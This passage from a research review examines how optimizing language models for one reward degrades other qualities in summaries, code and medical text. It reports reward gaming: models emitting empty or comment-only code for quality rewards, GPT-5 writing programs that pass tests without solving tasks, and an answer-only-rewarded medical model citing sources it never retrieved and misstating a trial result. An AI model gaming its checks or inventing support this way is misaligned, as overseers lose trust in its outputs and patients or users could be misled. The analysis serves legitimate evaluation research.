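| Supported by the article | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% | 23.6% |
| Salient | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% | 62.6% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 30.3% |

The raters judged the version with the lowest ROUGE score best on all three questions. Judged only by ROUGE and length, the model would have seemed to become more faithful by writing shorter and worse summaries. Comprehensibility barely changed, at about 99 percent.

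The conflict comes from the reference summaries. The dataset, XSum, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary for the rest, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat. Raters judged fewer than a quarter of the references to be supported, so a summary could lose ROUGE points by leaving out an unsupported claim.

Still, the model did leave things out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 changes that flipped the classifier's verdict during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail. For example, it cut the words "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a sentence about two arrests after a boy's death. Most readers of a one-sentence news summary probably don't need that detail, but one dropped from a summary of a patient's record could be important. Asking raters about salience wouldn't necessarily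 reveal such omissions.

Model size also mattered. With the same reward and settings, the smallest model (220 million parameters) learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while the two larger models (770 million and 11 billion) hardly changed the length of theirs. This fits the example of the 12 key points, since a model that can't tell which doubtful statements are true has to drop them all. A larger model may be able to avoid this trade-off.

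The classifier also missed many errors. It passed 94.7 percent of the summaries from the α = 0.1 version, while people found only 56.6 percent fully supported. Most of the remaining errors were small additions such as names and job titles. One summary correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, but the article never gave his job. Since the classifier accepted most of these additions, more training on the same reward would have done little to remove them.

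### Repairing one fault at a time

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, gave a language model finished summaries, told it what was wrong with them, and had it write corrected versions. They used no reinforcement learning, so any trade-off had to come from the editing itself. The first four kinds of revision in the table all come from Llama-3.1-8B, given different instructions. ReFeed is that model after supervised training on examples of careful revision.

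| Faults to repair | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three together | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| All three, ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that improving one quality harms others, but their evidence is mixed. Repairing faithfulness lowered completeness by only half a point, which was not statistically significant, and when a larger model found the errors, completeness rose slightly to 47.1. Two earlier methods for repairing faithfulness lowered completeness more, by 2.6 and 3.6 points. Completeness can fall when an editor deletes a whole sentence to remove one wrong phrase, and a better editor can avoid this by replacing only the phrase.

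Repairing only completeness even raised the other two scores, which may be partly due to how the scores are calculated. Faithfulness is the share of sentences without a factual error, so a summary with one false sentence out of four scores 75 percent. Adding a correct sentence raises the score to 80 percent, although the false sentence is still there.

Conciseness and completeness conflict more clearly. Repairing conciseness lowered completeness by 2.2 points, and better error detection still left a loss of 0.9 points. The order of repairs also mattered when the model fixed one quality at a time with no memory of earlier steps. Completeness ended at 63.2 if the model repaired completeness last, but at 55.3 if it repaired conciseness last.

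ReFeed improved all three qualities, partly because its training examples included only revisions that did so. Other researchers have instead trained on whichever quality currently scores lowest. But ReFeed fell short of the best single-purpose revisions by 2.0 points on completeness and 2.9 on conciseness. The original summaries had so many faults that a good revision could improve all three qualities at once, and a trade-off appeared only near the top scores.

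### Omissions in the newest studies

In these older studies, better objectives or instructions removed the losses in readability, relevance and completeness. In research from 2026, omission is the loss that most clearly persists.

In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on event extraction, which means listing the events in a text and filling in who did what, where and with what. Each phrase that fills a role is called an argument. Because the test data include the correct arguments, they could count omissions exactly. They started with a baseline model that had rewards for accuracy and valid formatting, then added rewards for using phrases that appear in the text, for not listing too much, for coverage, and for exact phrase boundaries, first one at a time and then all together.

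Every version made fewer total errors than the baseline but missed more arguments. The penalty for listing too much brought the largest drop in total errors, 8,315. The reward for phrases that appear in the text caused the largest rise in missing arguments, 2,422. With all the rewards together, total errors fell by 6,639 while missing arguments rose by 956.

The usual accuracy score can hide this kind of loss. F1 combines precision and recall, and can be written as

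$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{extra} + \text{missing}}$$

Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 correct arguments and adds 60 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.55. After training, it finds 55 and adds 25 wrong ones. F1 rises to 0.61 and total errors fall from 100 to 70, but the model now misses 45 correct arguments instead of 40.

Adjali and colleagues see a consistent tension between precision and recall. That is plausible, but their coverage reward may not have been a fair test. It compares how many events and arguments the model lists with how many it should have listed, without checking whether they are correct. A model that lists four arguments when there are four to find gets full credit for arguments even if two are wrong and two are missing. The accuracy reward does check correctness, but under it a model can make up for missing more arguments by listing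 fewer extra ones. A stronger reward for finding the right arguments might have prevented the loss.

*KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss that the designers chose. Their system at Tencent answers questions about long histories of what users clicked, viewed and read. The final stage of training subtracts points for four kinds of error and adds a bonus for completeness. The penalty is 0.45 for fabrication, 0.24 each for wrong dates and faulty logic, and only 0.07 for a "missed detection", where the model reports finding nothing although the history contains something relevant.

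Suppose the model identifies something as relevant and is right with probability $p$. Naming it has an expected penalty of $0.45(1-p)$, and reporting nothing has an expected penalty of $0.07p$. If we ignore the completeness bonus, the model should name it only if $p$ is above 0.45/0.52, or about 87 percent.

| Answers with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 33.5% | 4.5% |
| No errors at all | 56.0% | 90.0% |

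Missed detections rose by 1.5 percentage points according to the main judge and 1.3 according to human raters. The share of complete answers stayed at about 91 percent, so the model didn't reduce fabrication just by withholding information. Nearly everyone would accept 1.5 points more missed detections for 29 points less fabrication, which is a large improvement even if both errors have the same weight. But Hui and colleagues report no run with a higher penalty for missed detections, so it's unclear whether missed detections had to rise at all.

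### Contradictions and the number of claims

The most recent of these studies has a loss that appeared when the researchers removed part of the reward. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary of a conversation. After each message the model rewrites the summary within a fixed length, and an assistant then replies using only the summary and the latest messages. The full reward has three parts:

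- Task: how accurately the final summary describes the user's goals, preferences and mood.
- Sufficiency: how much the summary helps a second model, the critic, predict the information that the assistant will need.
- Consistency: how well the previous summary and the new message account for what the model has written.

The consistency reward for a summary $z$ is

$$r_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_i \left[\log q(z_i \mid z_{<i}, h) - \log q(z_i \mid z_{<i})\right]$$

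where $q$ is the critic's probability for each token, $z_{<i}$ is the summary up to that token, $|z|$ is the number of tokens, and $h$ is the previous summary plus the new exchange. If the user mentions being vegetarian, the word "vegetarian" becomes much more likely given $h$ and earns a reward. If nothing in $h$ suggests it, the word earns roughly nothing or loses points. Sufficiency alone doesn't discourage guessing, because a plausible guess about the user can help predict what the assistant will need even if the user never said it.

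GPT-4.1 split each final summary into claims and checked them against the conversation. The last column is an estimate from the reported averages.

| Rewards | Share of claims contradicted | Supported claims per summary | Contradicted claims per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 11.04% | 18.7 | 2.4 |
| Task | 7.04% | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Task and sufficiency | 6.48% | 22.0 | 1.6 |
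| All three | 4.27% | 40.3 | 1.9 |

Dropping the consistency reward raised the share of contradicted claims from 4.27 to 6.48 percent and nearly halved the number of supported claims. The full reward was therefore better on both precision and the amount of correct information, which is good evidence that a trade-off between the two is avoidable.

But the summaries with the full reward contained so many more claims that the number of contradicted claims was probably no lower, and perhaps slightly higher. As with Mahmoud's medical answers, the conclusion depends on whether a developer looks at the share of claims that are contradicted or the number.

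In a second test, the model summarized scientific papers as it read them. Compared with the reward without the consistency term, the full reward raised the share of contradicted claims from 0.56 to 1.06 percent, a small loss of precision that few readers would notice. It also raised the score on questions about the papers from 51.5 to 66.4 percent.

Training on the task reward alone produced summaries that scored 8.79 out of 10 on the task, close to the 9.00 reached with all three rewards. But GPT-4.1 rated simulated users' satisfaction 0.30 points lower with these summaries than with no summary at all, and 0.05 points higher than with no summary when training used all three rewards. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to false and missing details earlier in the conversation, which misled the assistant but didn't affect the task reward because it scored only the final summary.

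## Code: whether passing tests brings security and maintainability with it

Code differs from summaries and medical advice in that a computer can check whether it works. Tests avoid many of the errors that judges make, such as favoring long answers or confident wording. But most tests check only whether a program does what the user asked for. If the reward depends only on passing them, security and maintainability (how easily other programmers can understand and change the code) don't count, and both could get worse while the pass rate rises. Learning to write correct code might also teach a model to write better code in general.

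### Three ways to score a program

The usual measure of correctness is pass@1, the chance that a single program from the model passes every hidden test for a task. If a model writes ten programs for a task and four pass, its pass@1 on that task is 40 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose the task is to look up a customer by name. A program that pastes the name straight into a database command will pass any test that uses ordinary names. But an attacker can type a "name" that contains a command of their own and read the whole database.

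Static analysis looks for such faults without running the program. Tools such as Bandit, CodeQL and SonarQube check the code against a list of rules and report risky calls, needless complexity or missing documentation. Running them takes little effort, but they often give different results. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, cites a comparison in which Bandit flagged 28 to 46 percent of generated programs and CodeQL 9 to 17 percent of the same code. In another study, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand.

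An analyzer also finds almost no problems in an empty file, so code can score well on security without working. Joint measures avoid this by counting a program only if it both works and resists attack. CWEval runs security tests written by experts alongside the functional ones. BaxBench has models write the server side of a web application, which is then tested and attacked. SusVibes similarly evaluates coding agents that work in existing software projects. A joint score also can't be calculated from separate scores. If 60 percent of programs work and 60 percent are secure, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could meet both conditions.

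### What 628 studies measured

Kadam's paper reviews 628 studies of ways to make generated code more maintainable, faster or more secure. Only 70 of them, or 11 percent, measured any of these qualities besides the one they were trying to improve. So when a method reduces security flaws, readers usually can't tell whether it also makes the code slower or harder to read.

Correctness got more attention, as 84 percent of the studies measured it. Kadam had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers and record the direction of each effect, then reviewed the results. In the 561 cases where a method improved its target quality, correctness changed as follows:

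| Correctness | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 257 | 46% |
| Unchanged | 51 | 9% |
| Mixed | 65 | 12% |
| Fell | 27 | 5% |
| Not reported | 161 | 29% |

Correctness clearly fell in only about one case in twenty. That is fairly reassuring, but there are six unreported cases for every known fall, and researchers have little incentive to publish a loss. The counts are also approximate, since a second coder disagreed with about a fifth of the recorded directions. Kadam estimates that the true number of falls could be from 11 to 44.

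### The same number of attempts

Many of these methods call the model several times, for example to write a program, criticize it and revise it. Any such method looks good compared with a single attempt, because several attempts usually beat one. Kadam therefore compared nine methods against best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n programs and a script discards those that fail the examples in the prompt, then keeps the one with the fewest analyzer findings, weighted by severity.

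These are some of the results for Claude Opus 5.5, with four calls for every method except the single attempt:

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating (1–5) | Works and is secure (CWEval) | HumanEval+ pass@1 | New contests pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.4 | 4.30 | 74.9% | 96.4% | 69.8% |
| Instruction to write good code | 20.0 | 4.42 | 66.9% | 99.1% | 68.7% |
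| Self-criticism and revision | 20.5 | 4.31 | 71.7% | 89.5% | 67.9% |
| Analyzer feedback | 7.8 | 4.53 | 79.9% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 4.73 | 78.2% | 98.1% | 68.0% |

Analyzer feedback, in which the model revises its code to remove reported issues, left about half as many issues as best-of-four. Yet the judge, which rated readability and maintainability, preferred the best-of-four programs for all four models that Kadam tested. Removing the issues an analyzer reports evidently doesn't always make code easier to maintain.

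Analyzer feedback also lowered the HumanEval+ score by 6.2 points compared with a single attempt, even though the method kept a revision only if the program still passed the public examples. For one of Google's Gemma 4 models, the drop was 9.9 points. Neither model's score fell on programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which were too recent for any of the models to have seen. HumanEval+ is an older benchmark that has probably leaked into training data, so the models may have memorized some answers that revision then altered. Kadam also points out that a model scoring 96 percent can lose many more points than it can gain.

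Kadam tested 66 published methods on one Gemma model. By point estimates, 51 improved their target quality over a single attempt. But only one reliably beat best-of-n, which is no more than chance would produce, and 22 were reliably worse. Of the 29 methods meant to improve security, 23 triggered fewer security warnings than best-of-n, but only 6 produced more programs that were both working and secure. Counting only warnings would therefore make these methods look far better than measuring function and security together.

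### Stronger models and insecure code that works

The best evidence that good qualities come together is Kadam's comparison of thirteen models available in October 2026. Each model made a single attempt at every task:

| Models | New contests | Works and is secure (CWEval) | Works and is secure (BaxBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading closed models | 67–70% | 73–75% | 56–59% |
| Seven leading open-weight models | 41–62% | 57–69% | 40–52% |
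| Three less capable open-weight models | 22–28% | 45–49% | 26–33% |

Models that solved more contest problems also wrote more secure and maintainable code by default. The contest score had a correlation of 0.97 with the BaxBench score, 0.90 with the judge's rating of maintainability, and −0.96 with the number of maintainability issues per line. But its correlation with efficiency was only 0.22 when Kadam measured efficiency by the number of instructions the processor had to run.

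This doesn't prove that learning to pass tests caused the other improvements. The thirteen models differ in size, data and training methods, and the developers of the strongest ones may well have trained them on security and style directly.

A large gap also remains between working code and secure code. On SusVibes, each of the ten leading models wrote code that passed the functional tests but failed the security tests on 38% to 44% of tasks. The gap for maintainability seems smaller. FrontierCode adds a code-quality rubric to its functional checks, which lowered scores by only 1 to 8 points.

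A persistent gap isn't a regression, because it doesn't tell us whether the code used to be more secure. Suppose two versions of a model attempt the same 100 tasks:

| Result | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 5 | 30 |
| Works but is insecure | 10 | 40 |
| Doesn't work | 85 | 30 |

The newer version scores six times as high on the joint measure. Its working programs are also less likely to be insecure: 57 percent are, down from 67 percent. But a team that ships every program that passes its functional tests would ship four times as many insecure programs with the newer version. This is a category regression if the team counts insecure programs per task, but not if it counts them per working program.

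Code can also deteriorate without training. In SlopCodeBench, which Kadam cites, agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and the structure of the code got worse in 77 percent of runs. In another experiment, GPT-4o repeatedly tried to improve ten initially secure programs, and after five rounds critical vulnerabilities had increased by 37.6 percent.

### More issues per program, fewer per line

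A comparison of successive versions of one model comes closer to showing a regression. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) used SonarQube to analyze Java programs that five models wrote for 4,442 tasks. All three work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube, and they conclude that developers should use static analysis on generated code.

Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77.0 percent of the tests, up from 72.5 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But SonarQube rated 13.7 percent of the newer model's bugs "blocker", the most severe class, compared with 7.1 percent for the earlier model, or about 58 blocker bugs compared with 25. The newer model's programs were 29 percent longer, but they still had about 80 percent more blocker bugs per line.

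This is a category regression from one version to the next, but its cause is unclear because Anthropic presumably changed much more than one reward between the two models. The overall bug rate fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.14 per 1,000 lines, so the regression shows up only when the most severe bugs are counted separately.

Sabra and colleagues also report no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its code. Dividing their totals by tasks and by lines gives a clearer picture:

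| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Issues per task | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 1.48 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 0.88 | 32.4 |

When the models are ranked by pass rate, each one wrote longer programs than the one below it, with more issues per task but fewer per line. The paper's own measure, issues per passing task, doesn't resolve the conflict between these two trends because it divides the issues in all programs, including those that failed, by the number of programs that passed.

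Code length could also explain part of Kadam's correlation for maintainability issues, which are counted per line. It can't explain the joint security scores in the same way, because those count whole programs.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of length in 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. For example, correct solutions from Qwen3-235B had 5.2 style and code-quality findings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but findings per 100 lines of code fell from 46 to 34.

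In Huang and colleagues' study, programs that passed the tests had fewer maintainability issues than programs that failed, but the models with the highest pass rates tended to write longer and more complex code. When they repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, a set of short functions, higher pass rates more often went with fewer issues flagged by the analyzers. The study can't show whether passing tests brings security, because programming puzzles offer almost nothing to attack and the analyzers found hardly any security issues in any model's code.

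### Before and after reinforcement learning

To tell whether training causes a regression, researchers have to test the same model before and after training. Kadam did this with two Gemma 4 models, training them with GRPO and a reward for code that passed its tests and had no analyzer findings. All results in the table use best-of-four sampling, so only the training differs within each pair.

| Measure | 31B, untrained | 31B, trained | 26B, untrained | 26B, trained |
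|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Judge's rating (1–5) | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Works and is secure (CWEval) | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| Works and is secure (BaxBench) | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| HumanEval+ pass@1 | 94.0% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| New contests pass@1 | 29.1% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| Efficiency score | 80.8 | 78.9 | 77.0 | 79.1 |

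Maintainability issues, which the reward was designed to reduce, fell by about a third in both models. The changes in joint security, contest results and efficiency were all within the margin of error. The only clear loss was on HumanEval+, where the larger model lost about as much as the smaller one gained. These runs therefore give no good evidence that training made security worse, although a drop of a few points could have gone undetected.

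But the reward in these runs included more than passing tests. Kadam didn't run the more revealing experiment, which would reward passing tests alone and measure security before and after training. Of the 124 studies in the review that trained a model, only 15 measured a quality that the training didn't target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that qualities left out of the reward should suffer if they compete with the rewarded ones, but researchers have barely tested this for code.

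Training can also change how programs fail. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) sorted the failed programs from a benchmark of three open models. About 60 percent gave the wrong output, 25 percent printed nothing, 8 percent timed out, 5 percent crashed and 2 percent ran out of memory.

They then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.6 times a score for function plus 0.4 times a score for security, based on Bandit's findings. The model had already had supervised training on similar problems, and on 20 test prompts, 45 percent of its programs were valid Python. After one run of reinforcement learning, only 15 percent were valid, yet the average reward was still 0.40. A program that isn't valid Python gets 0 for function, but it gets full marks for security because Bandit reports nothing wrong with it:

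$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$$

The number of programs with syntax errors rose from 11 to 17 out of 20, but the total reward score did not change. A run that continued from this one raised the share of valid programs to 60 percent, and one program passed at least one test.

With 20 prompts, much of this could be chance. The reported rewards also don't quite fit the paper's formula, which gives any valid program at least 0.12 for function. By that rule, the model should have averaged at least 0.45 before reinforcement learning.

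*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) gives a much larger breakdown of failures, covering nine open models, 2,707 problems and 12 programming languages. Compile errors made up 63 percent of failures. Stronger models had a smaller share of compile errors and a larger share of crashes and wrong answers. Arefin compared different models, but training a single model might cause a similar shift. Suppose that out of 100 programs, compile errors fall from 60 to 20, wrong answers rise from 20 to 30, and correct programs rise from 20 to 50. The pass rate has more than doubled, but there are also 50 percent more wrong answers, which users are much more likely to overlook than compile errors.

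### Rewarding quality and losing function

The opposite failure, in which code scores well on quality but does nothing, is better documented. Kadam describes REAL, a training method that rewards code for security, maintainability and passing tests. When its developers rewarded quality alone, the model learned to produce empty code or only comments. In another study Kadam cites, effectively empty output scored 100 percent on the Maintainability Index, a common formula based on length and complexity.

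Requiring code to pass tests makes it harder for a rising score to hide a worsening type of error, but doesn't prevent it. On a benchmark designed to catch programs that pass the tests without solving the problem, GPT-5 wrote such programs for 76 percent of tasks.

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o repeatedly revise its programs, without further training, to fix issues found by the analyzers Bandit and Pylint. A serious security issue lowered a program's score by 30 points and a style issue by 3. A program that failed any test scored minus infinity, so fixing other issues could not make up for a failed test. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with security issues fell from 45 to 13 percent, and the share that passed the tests rose from 37 to 47 percent.

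More than half of the programs therefore still failed at the end. If both the old and new versions of a program failed, the procedure kept the one with fewer issues, so the gate did nothing to stop GPT-4o from tidying a broken program or even deleting parts of it.

One example from Blyth and colleagues shows how a fix can satisfy an analyzer but break the program. A function counted the rows in a database table by inserting the table's name into a command, which Bandit flagged as a security risk. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, and the researchers count the issue as resolved. But the database was SQLite, which accepts placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new version would produce an error every time.

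Training for security can have a similar effect. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, tested ProSec, an earlier method that trains models on pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs. On CyberSecEval, a benchmark of security-sensitive tasks, it had these effects:

| Model | Safe | Functional | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
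| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5 → 77.0% | 36.3 → 13.9% | 21.0 → 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4 → 71.7% | 45.6 → 22.7% | 26.5 → 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5 → 69.3% | 54.3 → 25.7% | 32.0 → 16.1% |

The joint score is the average of

$$f \times s$$

where $f$ is how well a program works, from 0 to 1, and $s$ is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. Safety improved on all three models while function fell by more than half. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so a language model graded that part, but on CWEval, which does run tests, ProSec also lowered function in all three models.

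The paper's own method, SecCoderX, uses reinforcement learning and a separate model that detects vulnerabilities. Writing tests for its 24,000 training prompts would have been expensive, so the reward instead compares each program with the one that the untrained model wrote for the same prompt:

$$R = \text{format} + \text{safety} + \text{length} + \text{safety} \times \text{length} \times (1 + \text{similarity})$$

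The format score is 1 if the answer marks its code correctly. The safety score is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the program is between 30 percent shorter and 50 percent longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 percent shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50 percent shorter or longer. The similarity score compares the structure of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1.

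The product makes a large difference to programs that become safe by dropping code. The similarity values here are made up:

| Program | Reward without the product | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, same length | 2 | 2 |
| Safe, same length, similarity 0.8 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Safe, 40% shorter, similarity 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Safe, almost empty, similarity 0 | 1 | −3 |

If the scores were simply added, a model could earn a higher reward by deleting 40 percent of a program to remove a vulnerability. Multiplying the scores would make that deletion earn less than leaving the program unsafe, and the model would earn the most by fixing the vulnerability and keeping the rest of the program.

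Averaged over the two security benchmarks, SecCoderX raised the joint score by 2.0 to 3.5 points on the three models. The function score rose by 2.4 points on CodeLlama and fell by about a point on each Qwen model. On CWEval alone, the Qwen models lost 2.6 and 4.1 points of function, or three to five of the benchmark's 119 tasks. These losses are far smaller than ProSec's, but the reward is based only on a program's resemblance to one that might have worked, with no test of whether the program itself works.

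A joint score can also hide a loss. When Wu and colleagues removed the similarity score from the reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's function score fell by 5.6 points, but its joint score rose by 0.5. A program that works but is insecure adds nothing to the joint score, so breaking it doesn't lower that score. A developer comparing the two rewards by joint score alone would have picked the one that produced more broken code.

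## Medical text: invented statements, omissions and judges that miss them

Developers can test a program by running it, but they have to check a clinical note against the consultation it describes. Discharge summaries, radiology reports and answers that a model bases on documents it has looked up also have to be checked against their sources. An invention, which most papers call a hallucination, is a statement that the source doesn't support. An omission is important information in the source that the text leaves out.

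*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. Two of them invented physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who was on the call can catch this error by reading the note, because the false statement appears in it.

An omission leaves no sentence for a reviewer to question. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, point out that finding one means going through the patient's record, deciding which facts matter, and checking whether the summary covers them. Most of the source doesn't belong in the note, so the reviewer has to pick out the harmful omission among many sensible ones. In the rehabilitation sessions that Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*,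 the therapists' own notes kept about one word for every 13 spoken.

Invented statements and omissions also cause different kinds of harm. An invented dose can lead straight to the wrong treatment, but a later reader can at least check it against the prescription. If an allergy is left out of the record, a later reader has no reason to look for it.

Some lists of medical errors cover only inventions. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) sorts false statements in discharge summaries into seven types: wrong diagnoses, medications, test results, times, numbers and negations, plus events that never happened. It also grades the evidence for each sentence, from strong support to direct contradiction. Its list has no type for omissions, so an empty summary would count as error-free. That is reasonable for a tool that detects false statements, but it would be a poor measure of overall quality.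 Radiology reports can contain both omissions and inventions. Ye and colleagues cite a review in which 12 of 15 studies reported missing clinical details, and another study in which about 40 percent of sentences from strong models may have contained inventions.

### Counting both errors in the same notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports two error rates for clinical notes that later papers often repeat, 1.47 percent for invented statements and 3.45 percent for omissions. The team ran 18 experiments, each on 25 consultations, mostly with different prompts for GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The team classed an error as major if it could change the patient's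 diagnosis or treatment.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them makes the gap look much smaller than it is. There were nine omissions for every invention. A single invention is more likely to cause harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but the average note had over three times as many major omissions as major inventions.

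They also divided the inventions into four types. Fabrications made up 43 percent, and negations, which deny something established in the consultation, made up 30 percent. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major inventions were most common in the note's treatment plan, where a colleague may act on them directly.

The averages don't describe any particular product, because they pool good and bad prompts and one experiment used notes that clinicians wrote. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published invention rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, and Asgari's figure is at the bottom of that range.

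In other counts, too, omissions are at least as common as inventions. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 inventions. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors. Many of these errors may be fairly harmless, since *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

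Asgari's experiments also show whether reducing one error raised the other:

| Change | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt to one with detailed style rules | Rose slightly, mostly minor | Fell, both major and minor |
| Earlier structured prompt to the same style-rule prompt | Major: 4 → 1 | Major: 24 → 10; minor: 114 → 74 |
| Successive prompts for notes in a fixed data format | 4 → 3 | Major: 61 → 0; minor: 130 → 54 |
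| Extracting facts before writing the note | Major: 4 → 25; minor: 5 → 29 | Major: 24 → 47; minor: 114 → 188 |
| New template method | Major rose | Minor rose |

Only the change in the top row clearly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Elsewhere, a better prompt reduced both and a worse one increased both. This fits the earlier point that precision and recall must trade off only in a model that already makes the best use of what it knows. With 25 notes per experiment, though, a difference of one or two inventions could be due to chance. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the original prompts.

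### A reward for the final answer alone

Training puts a pressure on a model that changing its prompt doesn't. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, a drug and disease database, and research abstracts. The model writes a short list of claims, cites a search result for each, and then answers.

Qwen2.5-7B first learned the procedure through supervised training, only on examples whose claims matched the evidence. It was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One version earned a reward only for a correct final answer, and another also had to support its claims.

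GPT-5.5, which played no part in training, graded the results from 0 to 5 on each of five qualities. The composite score is the plain average of the five grades.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Answer-only reward | With faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
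| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| **Composite** | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Exam accuracy | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims without a supporting citation | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |

With the answer-only reward, correctness rose by 0.60, relevance by 0.30 and consistency by 0.78, while factual support fell by 0.43 and the overclaiming grade by 0.10. These changes sum to +1.15, so the composite, which is the average of the five grades, rose by 0.23. Factual support could have fallen by 1.58 points, to 1.67, before the composite stopped rising, even though a grade of 2 already means that many important claims lack evidence. With the actual decline, the composite would have stopped rising only if factual support had carried about 48 percent of the weight instead of 20.

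The team replicated the result with a model twice the size. The share of unsupported claims again doubled, from 15.2 to 30.5 percent, while the composite score rose slightly, from 3.58 to 3.62.

In one example, the question is how to treat a man with diabetes who has had a heart attack. The model trained on answers alone recommended the right drugs but claimed that one of them, empagliflozin, had cut major cardiovascular events by 38 percent in a trial. The trial found a 14 percent reduction in those events and a 38 percent reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model had never retrieved the trial. Since its final answer was correct, it would have earned the full reward.

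Chen and colleagues call the unsupported claims fabrications, but the count includes true claims that lack a citation, so false statements may not have doubled. The correctness grade rose at the same time. Still, a doctor who follows the citations will find no support for nearly a third of the claims.

With the answer-only reward, the faithfulness score fell steadily throughout training while accuracy rose. Stopping early would have limited this decline, but accuracy would also have risen less.

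To find out whether the models relied on their searches, the team replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the model trained on answers alone and by 16.6 points for the one with the faithfulness reward. So the answer-only model was mostly answering from memory and citing sources it hadn't relied on. But because the faithful model relies more on its searches, it does worse when they go wrong, scoring 58.5 percent with the irrelevant results, compared with 69.4 percent for the answer-only model.

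### What the faithfulness reward repaired

The second version's reward was

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

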